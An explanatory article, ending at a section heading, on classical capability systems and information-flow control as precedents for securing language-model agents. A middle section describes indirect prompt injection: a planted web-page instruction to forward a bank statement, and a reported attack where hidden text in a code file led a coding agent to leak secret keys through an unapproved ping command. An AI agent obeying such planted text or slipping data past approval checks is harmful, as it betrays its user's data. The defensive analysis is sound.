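# Classical capability systems and information-flow control as precedents for agent security

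## How does controlling where data flows differ from controlling who may read it?

Capabilities and information-flow control both limit the damage an untrusted program can do. A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and authorises its holder to use it, so a program with few capabilities can reach few resources. Information-flow control applies once a program has the data. The system labels the data and restricts where anything derived from it may travel. Researchers worked out the foundations of both techniques between the mid-1960s and the early 1980s, mostly for large shared machines and often with military secrets in mind. Interest has returned because of language-model agents, programs in which a large language model reads text from many sources and then acts with a user's authority.

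Both techniques are easiest to understand by comparison with ordinary access control, the scheme of users and file permissions in nearly every operating system. Flow control was developed because of a particular weakness in access control.

### Access control and the Trojan horse

Access control starts with *principals*, the parties on whose behalf a program acts or a system protects data, such as users, companies or websites. The literature calls a running program a *subject* and a passive container of information, such as a file or database table, an *object*. In *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993), Sandhu insists on distinguishing users from subjects because one user can have many subjects running at once, and those subjects may have different rights.

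A grid can record who may do what, with a row for each subject, a column for each object and the permitted operations in each cell. This is the *access matrix*. Most of its cells are empty, so real systems store it in pieces. A system that stores it by columns keeps a list with each file of who may use that file, an *access-control list*. A system that stores it by rows gives each subject a list of the things it may use, which is roughly what a capability system does. (The choice matters for the confused deputy, a program with authority of its own that someone without that authority leads it to misuse. It makes no difference to the problem below.)

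The *reference monitor* is the trusted component that consults the matrix. It checks every security-relevant request against the policy, and no program can bypass it. It belongs to the *trusted computing base*, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security policy to hold. This base usually also includes the hardware and the core of the operating system. The policy should hold even if everything outside the base is buggy or hostile. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, draws the same boundary for agents and puts the language model outside it.

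In most systems the owner of a file can edit that file's column of the matrix, so rights spread over time. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning cited a new result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that whether a right could ever reach the wrong subject may be undecidable in general. Miller and Shapiro complain in *Paradigm Regained* (2003) that people often misread this result. They say it shows that a designer can write rules for which no procedure can answer the question, while at least three actual protection systems have decidable rules. But even knowing exactly who could gain a right to a file would not show where its data could end up, because a program can copy the file without changing anybody's right to the original.

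In Sandhu's example, Tom owns a confidential file called Private and lets Dick, but not Harry, read it. Dick can copy its contents into a new file and, as that file's owner, let Harry read the copy. Tom's settings for Private don't change. This can also happen without Dick's knowledge. Harry could give him a text editor that works well but also secretly makes the copy and grants Harry access. Software that performs a hidden function besides its advertised one is called a *Trojan horse*. The reference monitor checks each of the editor's requests and correctly approves it, because Dick is entitled to make it.

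A program that may read a file can copy it anywhere it may write, and the check on reading doesn't control what happens to the copy. Miller and Shapiro distinguish *permission*, which covers what a subject may do directly to an object, from *authority*, which covers every effect it can bring about, including effects through other programs. If Alice may read the password file and sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read it without the permission. Harry likewise gains the authority to read Private without ever getting permission. The editor is dangerous because it runs with *ambient authority*, authority that a program uses just by running under some identity, without naming which permission it is using. Miller and Shapiro's example is the card game Solitaire, which on an ordinary system could search its player's email for things to sell without breaking any of the operating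 system's rules.

One remedy, the capability approach, is to give the editor less access. If it could access only Private and its own window, it could not create a file for Harry. This is probably enough for a text editor, but not for a program whose job requires both reading the secret and sending data out. Military research in the 1970s produced a different approach for that case.

### Bell-LaPadula: no read up, no write down

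Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out a general mathematical model of a computer system with precise notions of security and compromise. Later authors have published so many variants that, as Sandhu remarks, the exact meaning of "the Bell-LaPadula model" is no longer clear. His own minimal version is the easiest to follow. Every object has a *label*, a mark that records how secret it is, and so does every subject. The standard military levels are unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret, in rising order. With λ for the label, the two rules are:

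- **No read up.** A subject *s* may read an object *o* only if λ(*s*) ≥ λ(*o*).
- **No write down.** A subject *s* may write an object *o* only if λ(*s*) ≤ λ(*o*).

A request must satisfy both the access matrix and these label rules. Owners control the matrix, but no ordinary user can relax the label rules, which is why researchers call them *mandatory* controls.

The first rule is what anyone would expect of a classified filing system. The second, the "*-property" (read "star-property"), deals with the Trojan horse. Suppose Tom and Dick have secret clearance and Harry has none. If Dick runs Harry's editor at the secret level, the editor can read Private, but it can copy the text only into files that are secret or higher, which Harry cannot open. If Dick runs the editor at the unclassified level, it cannot read Private. In both cases the hidden code still runs, but it cannot pass the text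 to Harry.

The no-write-down rule applies to programs, not to people. A person with a secret clearance may write an unclassified letter, because the clearance expresses trust that they will leave the secrets out. A text editor is not trusted in this way, so the person logs in at the unclassified level to write the letter. Some programs must move information downwards, such as one that removes the sensitive parts of a report before release. The model exempts these programs from the rule and calls them *trusted subjects*. Each one becomes part of the trusted computing base, because the labels no longer prevent it from moving information downwards.

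The protection works only between levels. If Harry also had secret clearance, the editor could hand him the file as before. An unclassified program can also write to a secret file that it cannot read, and so can damage it. Some systems therefore let subjects write only at their own level. Changing a file's label can leak information, even when the new label is more restrictive. When a secret program relabels an unclassified file as secret, the file disappears from the view of unclassified users, and the program can use the disappearance to signal to them.

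### Biba: the same rules upside down

Bell-LaPadula does little to protect integrity, such as by stopping someone from wrecking a secret file. Everybody in a military organisation might need to run a route-planning routine that almost nobody should be able to change, and no single secrecy label expresses that combination. Biba proposed a second kind of label, for how trustworthy something is, and reversed Bell-LaPadula's rules for it. If ω is the integrity label, a subject *s* may read an object *o* only if ω(*s*) ≤ ω(*o*), and may write it only if ω(*s*) ≥ ω(*o*). A program therefore may not take input from a less trustworthy source or alter anything more trustworthy than itself.

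Biba's integrity rules add nothing new mathematically. As Sandhu points out, a designer can enforce them with Bell-LaPadula's mechanisms by putting low integrity at the top of the scale. But secrecy and integrity need separate labels. If one label serves for both, the two sets of rules together let each subject read and write only at its own level, so no information can move between levels.

The version above is *strict integrity*, and it refuses the read. Biba also described a more permissive *low-water-mark* policy, in which the read goes ahead and the reader's label falls to the level of what it has read:

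ω(*s*) becomes min(ω(*s*), ω(*o*)).

The subject may then write only to objects at or below its new, lower level. Biba proved that this rule is enough to stop low-integrity input from reaching higher-integrity data indirectly. In any chain of reads and writes, through however many programs, the last object changed never has a higher integrity label than the first.

This makes programming harder, because a program can lose the right to write its own output files halfway through a job because of something it read, and it can recover only by starting again. Biba found this disagreeable. He liked another variant even less, in which the integrity levels of written objects fall as well as those of the programs that write them. Careless behaviour would eventually reduce everything to the lowest level, an early instance of what later authors call *label creep*. He also described a looser policy that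 restricts writing upwards but not reading. It is much easier to work with, but it leaves every program responsible for checking its own inputs.

### Denning's lattice

Bell-LaPadula and Biba each set rules for reading and writing. Denning asked what properties any consistent set of flow rules must have. Her model has a set of security classes, a relation A → B meaning information in class A may flow into class B, and an operator ⊕ that gives the class of a result computed from two inputs. She defines information as flowing from one object to another whenever the first affects the value of the second.

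Most of the structure follows from requiring the flow rules to be consistent. If A → B and B → C, a program can copy a value from A to B and then to C, so banning the direct flow from A to C would be pointless, and the relation has to be transitive. If A → B and B → A, anything can move freely between the two classes, so one of them is redundant. If a program computes *c* := *a* + *b*, both inputs must be able to flow into the class of the result, A ⊕ B, since otherwise setting *b* to zero would turn a permitted addition into a forbidden copy. If A and B can each flow into C, a program can move their values there separately and then combine them, so A ⊕ B must also be able to flow into C. These last two points make A ⊕ B the *least upper bound*, or *join*, of A and B, which is the lowest class that both may flow into. A finite ordering of classes is a *lattice* if any two classes have a join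 and there is a lowest class for public information.

Military practice combines levels with *categories*, which mark subject areas. A label is a level together with a set of categories, so two levels, secret (S) and top secret (TS), and two categories, salary and medical, give eight labels. Data may flow from one label to another if the second has at least as high a level and includes all of the first's categories. The join of two labels has the higher of their levels and the union of their categories.

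| First input | Second input | Join | Labels that may receive the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (S, {salary}) | (S, {medical}) | (S, {salary, medical}) | (S, {salary, medical}) and (TS, {salary, medical}) |
| (TS, no category) | (S, {salary}) | (TS, {salary}) | (TS, {salary}) and (TS, {salary, medical}) |
| (TS, {salary}) | (S, {medical}) | (TS, {salary, medical}) | (TS, {salary, medical}) only |

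In the last row, neither input may flow into the other. Someone with a top-secret clearance for salaries cannot read a secret medical file, because the clearance lacks the medical category. A program that reads both files can write its output only at the top of the lattice, even if the output is a harmless count of employees. The number of possible labels doubles with each new category, though people use few of them. Sandhu reports a lattice drawn from military practice with four levels and eight categories, in which 21 of 1,024 possible labels were in use.

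Denning's rule for a running process *p* generalizes Bell-LaPadula. The process may read *a* only if *a* → *p*, and may write *b* only if *p* → *b*. Because the relation is transitive, *a* → *b* holds for everything the process reads and everything it writes. This is true whatever code the process runs, and it covers even *implicit flows*, in which the branch a program takes reveals a value without copying it. But ignoring the code also makes the rule crude, because it treats everything a process writes as though it contained everything the process may have read.

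ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system with military-style security levels and categories, still let a process with top-secret clearance write into an existing file of a lower class. On Denning's reading of its published description, such a process could move the contents of a top-secret file into an unclassified one.

An organisation may want secret material to reach the public only through a sanitising program. This policy would allow secret → sanitiser and sanitiser → public but forbid secret → public. A lattice cannot express it, because permitted flows in a lattice must be transitive. Sandhu says that systems typically treat such cases as exceptions outside the lattice.

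### Noninterference

Rules about reading and writing are a mechanism for keeping outsiders from learning anything about the secrets, but they do not quite state that goal. Goguen and Meseguer defined it in 1982. Under their definition, one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. In terms of data, *noninterference* means that changing secret inputs changes nothing an outsider can observe.

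The definition is easiest to use as a statement about two runs of the same program. Let *P* be a deterministic program with a public ("low") input *l* and a secret ("high") input *h*, and let low(…) stand for the part of its output that outsiders see. *P* is noninterfering if

low(*P*(*l*, *h*₁)) = low(*P*(*l*, *h*₂)) for every *l*, *h*₁ and *h*₂.

A payroll program might take the month as public input and one employee's salary as secret input. Suppose it runs twice for March, once with a salary of 40,000 and once with 90,000. If the public printouts differ, the program leaks. If they match, it has passed only for that month and that pair of salaries, and noninterference requires a match for every month and every pair. One can't tell from a log of a single run whether the program leaks, because the property depends on what would have happened with a different secret. This makes noninterference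 hard to monitor while a program runs, and helps explain why so much later research tried to prove it from the program's text.

Noninterference can cover leaks that rules about file access miss. Suppose a secret program uses nearly all of a machine's memory, and an unclassified program's request for memory is then refused. Neither program has read up or written down, yet the refusal has passed information to the unclassified program. By seizing and releasing memory in a pattern, the secret program can send it a whole message. This is a *covert channel*, a way of passing information through something not meant for communication. Noninterference covers such channels, which Bell-LaPadula omits, as long as whoever writes the model counts a refusal of memory among the things an outsider can observe.

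For integrity, the property is reversed, as in Biba's rules, so that changing untrusted inputs changes nothing trusted. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, credits it with giving the military's multilevel policies a formal foundation. Outside that setting, the full property is usually too strong. A login program must respond differently to right and wrong passwords, so its visible output depends on a secret by design. Useful systems therefore need some *declassification*, the deliberate and authorised lowering of a secrecy label.

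### A mail assistant

Suppose an assistant built around a language model can read its user's mailbox, open web pages and send mail. The model only turns text into text. The software around it treats some of the model's output as requests, such as to fetch a page or send a message, carries them out and adds the results to the model's next input. The user's instructions, her private mail and a stranger's web page all end up in the same input.

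*Prompt injection* is text placed in material that a language model reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) attributes it to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data. The paper distinguishes *direct* injection, where the attacker types into the prompt, from *indirect* injection, where the attacker plants the text in an email, web page or file that the agent reads later. Indirect injection is the threat to the mail assistant. For example, a web page might contain a line telling any assistant that reads it to forward its user's latest bank statement to a certain address. If the model complies, the assistant reads the mailbox and sends a message, both of which it is permitted to do. The attack resembles Dick's editor, except that the hidden function arrives after installation, as text in the material the assistant is meant to read,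 so nobody has to tamper with the program.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which an instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys from a configuration file. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`, which tests a network connection. The hidden instruction made the agent run `ping` with the secret as part of the address, and looking up that address sent the secret to the attacker's server.

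An attacker can also manipulate an agent without giving it instructions. In Girrens and Wang's example, the agent retrieves an invoice that contains the attacker's bank account number. The mail assistant could do everything its user asked, in the right order, and still send her accounts department the wrong number. Training a model to ignore stray commands would not help here, because the invoice contains none.

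The classical rules would stop all of this. Under Bell-LaPadula, an assistant that has read private mail can no longer write to an outside address. Under the low-water-mark policy, an assistant that has opened a stranger's web page drops to that page's level and can no longer send mail on its user's behalf. But the same rules also stop it from answering a supplier. Girrens and Wang measured a similar loss of usefulness in their own system, which labels data for both secrecy and integrity. With the label checks on, one standard injection attack never succeeded on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, but the system's baseline utility score on those tasks fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. They attribute most of the loss to the integrity checks, which reject plans that feed outside data into consequential actions. This result comes from a single, deliberately strict system, but the problem is recognisably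 the one Biba complained about.

### Which technique covers what

Capabilities limit what a program can reach, while flow control limits what happens to data after the program has read it. If the assistant has no capability to send mail, no web page can make it send any. If it can write only to the supplier, the bank statement cannot go to a stranger but could still go to the supplier. Once a program can both read the mailbox and write to someone outside, checking only what it can reach cannot distinguish a proper reply from one with the statement pasted in. Labels can make that distinction if they stay attached to the data as it moves through the program. Denning deliberately left some matters out of her model, such as which code a process may execute, and concluded that a practical system needs both access control and flow control.

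Capability researchers would draw the line between controlling access and controlling flow a little differently. Textbook results held that capability systems could not enforce Bell-LaPadula's *-property. Miller and Shapiro reply that those results considered only the arrangement of permissions and assumed every program was hostile. Real capability systems put small trusted programs between the untrusted ones, which allowed one-way communication between clearance levels. A program with no outgoing path cannot leak what it reads, except through a covert channel. Limiting what programs can reach therefore also limits where data flows, whenever a designer can keep the secret and the outgoing path in separate programs. The mail assistant currently has access to both the secret and an outgoing path.

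## How does a capability system stop a program from misusing its authority?

Even a program with few capabilities can become a confused deputy and misuse the authority it has. The name comes from Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer who published the standard example in 1988. He says the incident behind the example convinced him that capabilities were necessary.

### The compiler and the billing file

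Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler in a directory called SYSX and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff had also made the compiler record which language features people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory. To let it write to STAT, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed a program to write any file in its own directory.

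SYSX also held BILL, the company's billing information. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had the licence and allowed the request, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

It is hard to say what the compiler should have checked. It couldn't refuse to write to other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't refuse to write to SYSX either, because the code was older than that directory name and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. Protecting BILL with a special rule or moving it elsewhere would have left other sensitive files exposed, since a customer could have named STAT instead. The output code was correct until the staff granted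 the licence. To notice the problem, they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using. It was supposed to use the licence for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only a name, and the operating system approved it if either source of authority was enough, an arrangement known as ambient authority.

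Tymshare first tried a repair that Hardy calls switching hats. A new system call let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, so the compiler could try to open BILL with the customer's authority and be refused. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the call didn't cover programs' powers over things other than files. The rules for opening a file were also already growing, and they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors" the last time Hardy wrote them out. Adding a permission created security holes in programs that had been secure, while adding a restriction broke legitimate programs.

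In a capability system, the compiler starts with a capability to STAT, and the customer passes it another for the debugging file. The compiler writes statistics through its own capability and debugging output through the customer's. A customer without access to BILL has no capability to that file and so cannot pass one to the compiler, even if the customer knows the file's name. Nobody has to compare file names or consult a list of rules. Hardy's capability systems were usually smaller than comparable access-list systems because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms, although he had feared that capabilities would fill most of the machine's storage.

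### Passing a name and passing a file

Miller and Shapiro make the same point with two Unix commands that both copy one file to another:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt`
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

In the `cp` command, the *shell*, the program that interprets what the user types, passes `cp` two strings. `cp` has to turn those strings into files, so it needs permission to open any file its user might name. In the `cat` command, the shell opens both files and passes `cat` two *file descriptors*, numbers that refer to files already open. Unix still runs `cat` with all of its user's authority, but `cat` needs only the two descriptors, so an operating system could take away the rest of that authority and the copy would still work.

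So the least authority a program needs depends partly on how its user tells it what to work on. Ordinary systems support both the `cp` style and the `cat` style. Miller and Shapiro argue that capability systems differ mainly by removing the `cp` style, and that they extend the `cat` style only a little.

### Only connectivity begets connectivity

The word "capability" comes from a 1966 design by Dennis and Van Horn for computers shared by many users. Each computation has a list of capabilities, and its programs refer to an entry by its position in the list. The *supervisor*, the trusted core of the system, keeps the list, so a program cannot invent an entry. The operations in *Early Capability Architectures* include copying a capability to a subordinate computation with specified rights, passing one to a protected procedure, and looking up a text name in a directory to get the capability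 stored under it. A program can look up names only in directories it can already reach.

Miller and Shapiro distil this and later systems into the *object-capability model*. A program, a file and a device are all objects, and an object can affect another only by sending a message along a reference that it holds. Bob can come to hold a reference to Carol in four ways:

- He had it when the system started.
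- He created Carol. Creating an object returns the only reference to it.
- Whoever created Bob gave it to him at that moment.
- Alice, who already had references to both Bob and Carol, sent it to Bob in a message.

Miller and Shapiro sum this up as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no path of references joins two groups of objects, no object in either group can create one, because introducing the groups requires access to both. A designer can therefore find the most that an untrusted program could ever reach by tracing references, without reading the program's code.

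This reasoning fails if there is any other way to get a reference. C++ breaks the rules by letting a program turn an integer into a pointer. Java breaks them with mutable global variables, through which two objects can communicate without holding references to each other. The rules also don't protect plain data, such as a password that is just a string of characters, because any program that can work out the value can have it.

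### Three claims against capabilities

In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro reject three beliefs that had led researchers to avoid capabilities.

Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities and access-control lists are not equivalent, even though they can be described as the rows and columns of the same access matrix. The matrix shows permissions at only one moment, and the two kinds of system change it by different rules. They also note that an access list is attached to the file and refers to users, so a program must get the file's name from somewhere else. This separation between a file's name and the permission to use it caused the trouble at Tymshare. Because somebody has to keep the lists up to date, access-list systems in practice give rights to stable user accounts rather than to individual running programs.

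*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) later proved a version of this for a small programming language. In that language, access control allows every run that capabilities allow, and some others. For example, a program under access control may store a reference to something it has no right to write, and is refused only when it tries to write. Under the paper's capability rules, it can never obtain the reference. The result depends on the assumption that whoever holds a capability may use it. An earlier formal comparison left out that assumption and found the two systems equivalent, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a capability.

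Critics claimed that capability systems cannot enforce confinement, which means stopping authority from spreading. Their main evidence was an attack that Boebert described in 1984. In the attack, Alice has low clearance and may write to a low-level memory segment. Bob has high clearance and may read that segment. Alice stores her own capability to write to the segment inside it, as if it were data. Bob reads the capability and can then use it to copy secrets down to Alice's level.

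The attack works only if a program can send a capability anywhere it can send data. Nearly all capability systems have separate permissions for reading and writing data and for reading and writing capabilities. If no program may move capabilities between the levels, Bob can read Alice's data but never gets her capability. Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's result holds for systems that cannot distinguish capabilities from data, as when a capability is just a secret string of bits, though designers have found ways to protect some of those systems too.

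Access can be revoked in a capability system, although critics concluded otherwise because nobody can take a capability back from a program that holds it. Alice can give Bob a capability to a forwarder, a small object that passes his messages on to Carol until Alice switches it off. Bob still has his capability after that, but it no longer does anything. Redell described this arrangement in 1974.

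According to Miller and colleagues, the claims that capability systems cannot enforce confinement or revoke access come from a common comparison between capabilities and physical keys. Both claims are true of keys, because anyone can copy a key and hand it to anyone else. In the object-capability model, however, Alice can give Bob a capability only if she already has access to Bob.

### KeyKOS, EROS and Capsicum

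Hardy and his colleagues went on to build KeyKOS, a commercial capability system for IBM mainframes. It confined untrusted programs with *factories*, which Miller and Shapiro explain using the example of a sale. Max has written a calculator and wants to keep its code private. Cassie wants to use it on her financial records without sending them to Max. Max submits the code to a factory maker that both of them trust and gets back a factory, which contains the code and no capabilities. Cassie checks a mark showing that the trusted maker produced the factory, then uses the factory to create a calculator. The new calculator can reach only what she gives it, so it can't contact Max except through a covert channel. If Max offered her a calculator that was already running, she would have no such assurance, because she couldn't tell what capabilities it held.

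Karger's 1988 doctoral thesis shows how confused the debate over confinement had become. Miller and colleagues quote Karger calling confinement a fundamental problem for capability systems and then, eight pages later, reporting that KeyKOS achieves it with factories. The drawback he mentions is that KeyKOS sometimes needs two calls where another system needs one.

EROS, a research system that followed the KeyKOS design, has a similar component called a *constructor*. According to *Thinking About Capabilities* (Shapiro, 2004), the constructor examines the capabilities a new program would start with. The program passes if its only outside connections will be those its client supplies. It may also start with a capability to another constructor, if that constructor builds only confined programs.

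Shapiro and Weber published a formal verification of this mechanism in 2000. Miller and colleagues cite it as showing that a capability system can enforce both confinement and the *-property if it controls the movement of data and of capabilities independently. The proof covers only the mechanism's rules, and Shapiro says that nobody had verified the EROS code that implements them and that nobody would.

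Both systems started from capabilities, whereas Capsicum adds them to Unix. On FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, a process can enter a mode where it cannot use system-wide names, such as ordinary file paths, and must work through the descriptors it holds. This makes the `cat` style compulsory. Miller and colleagues had already described Unix file descriptors as nearly object capabilities. One difference they note is that an access list controls the sockets through which processes pass descriptors to each other, so on ordinary Unix that list determines how far descriptors can spread.

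### What the seL4 proofs cover

The verification that EROS lacked exists for seL4, a capability-based *microkernel*, a small operating-system core that leaves jobs such as file storage to programs outside it. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, describe a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, with a machine-checked proof that the C code implements its specification. The seL4 project has since extended the proofs, though not every property is available on every processor and configuration:

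- *Functional correctness*: the C code behaves exactly as its specification describes. This holds for all verified configurations.
- *Binary correctness*: the machine code matches the C code, so users no longer need to trust the compiler. This holds for some configurations.
- *Security*: without authorisation, a program cannot change another's data, interfere with its access to resources or learn its information. This also holds only for some configurations, and only if the system's builder sets up the permissions correctly. Secrecy holds between the kernel's scheduling domains and not between any two running threads.

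NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation that developed much of seL4, announced the secrecy proof as the first of its kind for a general-purpose kernel. The proof establishes *intransitive noninterference*, which lets information pass from one party to another only through an approved intermediary. This suits the policy of releasing secrets only through a sanitising program. The proof originally required the builder to disable device interrupts and *direct memory access*, which lets devices read and write memory without going through the processor.

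seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proofs take for granted that the hardware works, that the assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on ARM processors), and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code have put the kernel into a proper initial state. They also assume that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, and that devices with direct memory access are absent or well behaved. They do not cover timing channels at all.

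In more than fifteen years, the project has reported no functional-correctness defects in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code, while finding small defects in every class of unverified kernel code. These results are self-reported, but they are useful evidence because the same project produced both kinds of code.

The seL4 proofs cover the kernel and do not guarantee that programs running on it behave correctly. A compiler with a legitimate capability to the billing file can still write incorrect billing data to it.

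### When the deputy already holds the capability

Rajani and colleagues wanted to know exactly which attacks capabilities prevent. They treat the problem as a current one and count cross-site request forgery, a common attack on websites, as an example. Their definition looks at each location that an attacker wants to change. A program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, whatever code the attacker runs, at least one of these is true of every such location:

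1. Its final value would have been the same if the attacker had run any other code.
2. The attacker could have written that final value there directly.

Suppose a customer cannot write to the file BILL but can leave things in a shared slot, and the compiler writes its output to whatever file the slot refers to. In a capability system, the customer cannot use the compiler to write to BILL, because the customer cannot get a capability for BILL to put in the slot.

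Suppose the compiler copies a number from the slot into BILL. BILL will contain 41 if the customer leaves 41 and 42 if the customer leaves 42, so its final value depends on the customer and condition 1 fails. Condition 2 also fails, because the customer couldn't have written to BILL directly. Capabilities don't stop this attack, because the customer handled only a number and the compiler used a capability it was supposed to have. They also don't stop an implicit flow, such as when the compiler writes 41 to BILL if the customer has set a flag and 42 otherwise.

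*Provenance tracking* covers more cases. The system labels each value with the least trustworthy source that went into it, and refuses to write the value to a location whose owner is more trusted than that source. This catches the copied number. To catch the flag, the system must also treat anything the compiler writes inside a branch as influenced by the data that selected the branch. Rajani and colleagues proved that this fuller version prevents every confused-deputy attack in their language.

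| What the customer controls | Access control | Capabilities | Provenance of copied values | Provenance including branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which file the compiler writes to | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| The number it copies into BILL | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| A flag that selects what it writes to BILL | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |

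Capabilities prevent every attack if neither the deputy's code nor its initial memory contains a capability to anything the attacker wants to change. Rajani and colleagues concede that almost no practical program meets this condition. Full provenance tracking doesn't require it, but also blocks harmless programs, such as one that branches on less trusted data when there is no attacker.

Some influence over the bill is legitimate, since the compiler has to calculate it from the customer's source file and may charge more for a longer file. Rajani and colleagues allow for this with *endorsement*, a deliberate decision to accept less trusted data for a more trusted purpose. Their definition exempts code that the programmer has marked as an endorsement, and the programmer must then make sure that the customer can influence the bill only as intended.

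Rajani and colleagues present their result as a correction to the claim that capabilities make these attacks impossible, but *Capability Myths Demolished* rules out only the case where a malicious party names a resource that it shouldn't be able to access. It also warns that removing ambient authority does not guarantee that a deputy will never be confused. One could argue that a compiler that copies a bad number isn't confused in Hardy's sense, since it uses the intended authority, but the damage to the billing file is the same. The mail assistant that passes on a fraudulent invoice has this problem too, since it uses only permissions it is supposed to have.

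## How does a program hand over only part of its authority?

A program that holds a capability to a folder can pass it on, but the recipient can then do everything the holder could, for as long as it keeps the capability. The holder often wants to grant less, such as read-only access or access until Friday. In capability systems, programmers do this by writing a small intermediate object and handing that over instead. *Robust Composition*, Miller's doctoral thesis (2006), set out the main patterns in E, a programming language that he and others created in 1997. E applies the capability rules to the objects inside a program, so a programmer can restrict a single library or function.

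### What a language has to forbid

Ordinary object-oriented languages already provide most of what a capability system needs, because their objects act on each other through references. Miller says that a language must also forbid forged pointers, which C++ allows, and changeable global variables, which Java allows. It must also forbid access to another object's private state. Otherwise, a recipient could get the full capability by reading the private variable in which an intermediate object keeps it.

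The language must also control how new code enters a running program, so that the code starts with only the references that the loading program supplies. Java's loader lets that program decide what most names in the new code refer to, but some names always refer to Java's own system classes. A few of those classes carry authority that the loading program cannot withhold. E also has some fixed names, such as `true` and `throw`, but they carry no authority.

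### Read-only facets

Miller's examples are in E. The versions below use JavaScript, which later adopted some of the same ideas. Suppose `doc` is a document that its holder can read and write:

```js
function readOnly(doc) {
  return Object.freeze({ read: () => doc.read() });
}
```

This function returns a new object whose only operation is `read`. The recipient cannot write to the document, because the variable `doc` is visible only to the code inside `readOnly`. `Object.freeze` prevents anyone from changing the new object. Making a weaker capability from a stronger one is called *attenuation*, and the new object is called a *facet* of the document.

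Facets can also enforce Bell-LaPadula's rule against writing down. Miller and Shapiro build a one-way channel from a single variable with two facets. A program with low clearance gets a facet that stores a number in the variable, and a program with high clearance gets one that reads it. The low-clearance program cannot read back the number it wrote. The writing facet accepts only integers, so neither program can use the channel to pass the other a capability.

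### Caretakers and membranes

Suppose Alice lends a folder to Bob, a contractor, for the length of a project. To keep the code short, the folder is a function that takes a document's name and returns the document, and each document is a function that returns its current text. Alice can use a *caretaker*, Miller's name for Redell's revocable forwarder:

```js
function makeCaretaker(target) {
  let enabled = true;
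  const caretaker = (...args) => {
    if (!enabled) throw new Error("revoked");
    return target(...args);
  };
  const revoke = () => { enabled = false; };
  return [caretaker, revoke];
}
```

Alice keeps `revoke` and gives the caretaker to Bob's program, which uses it to open the budget. The caretaker passes the request to the folder and returns a direct reference to the budget document. When the project ends, Alice calls `revoke`. Bob's program can't open any more documents, but it can still use that reference to read every later revision of the budget. Miller warns that a caretaker is safe only if its creator can rely on the object behind it not to give out direct access.

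A *membrane* solves this by wrapping every reference that crosses the boundary, in either direction:

```js
function makeMembrane(target) {
  let enabled = true;
  function wrap(x) {
    if (isData(x)) return x;   // text and numbers
    return (...args) => {
      if (!enabled) throw new Error("revoked");
      return wrap(x(...args.map(a => wrap(a))));
    };
  }
  const revoke = () => { enabled = false; };
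  return [wrap(target), revoke];
}
```

When Bob's program opens the budget now, the membrane wraps the document before returning it. Both wrappers check the same variable, `enabled`, so one call to `revoke` disables the folder and every document that Bob has opened.

The membrane has to wrap arguments as well as results. Suppose Bob's program gives the folder a function to call with each document that changes. If the folder called that function directly, Bob's program would receive the unwrapped document. The membrane instead gives the folder a wrapped version of the function, which wraps each document before passing it to Bob's program.

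| After Alice calls `revoke`, can Bob's program… | Caretaker | Membrane |
|---|---|---|
| open another document? | No | No |
| read new revisions of a document it opened earlier? | Yes | No |
| keep text it has already read? | Yes | Yes |

A practical membrane must also wrap errors, because an error can carry a reference across the boundary. If Bob's program passes a wrapped document back to the folder, the membrane should remove the wrapper, or the folder's code will treat it as a different document. The Firefox browser uses membranes to separate scripts from different websites and to protect its own more powerful scripts. However, a membrane cannot stop the code on the other side from running forever or using up the program's memory.

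### Permission and authority

The caretaker shows why it matters to distinguish permission (direct access) from authority (which includes indirect effects). Bob's program only ever had permission to use the caretaker, which gave it indirect authority over the folder. Revocation removes that authority without changing anybody's permissions.

An audit of permissions alone can therefore mislead. In 1984, Karger and Herbert proposed giving a security officer a list of everyone with permission to use a compromised object. Bob would not appear on the list for Alice's folder, even though his program could open every document in it. Miller points out that this can happen without malice or mistake, simply because Alice follows good practice and grants restricted access through an intermediary.

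Nobody can in general calculate exactly what authority Bob's program will eventually have, because the answer depends on how all the programs involved behave. Miller compares this unknown set with two larger sets that an analyst can calculate:

actual authority ⊆ bound from known behaviour ⊆ bound from connections alone

If Alice bounds authority from connections alone, she must assume that any program might do anything its references allow. This bound is easy to calculate and covers every danger, but it rules out many safe designs because it allows for the possibility that even her caretaker might hand Bob the folder. She can get a tighter bound by taking into account the code of a few programs she has reason to trust, such as the caretaker, while still assuming the worst about Bob's. The tighter bound is safe only if she is right about the code she trusts, which is a reasonable condition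 for a caretaker of a few lines but harder to meet for a large web application.

### Caja and its rivals

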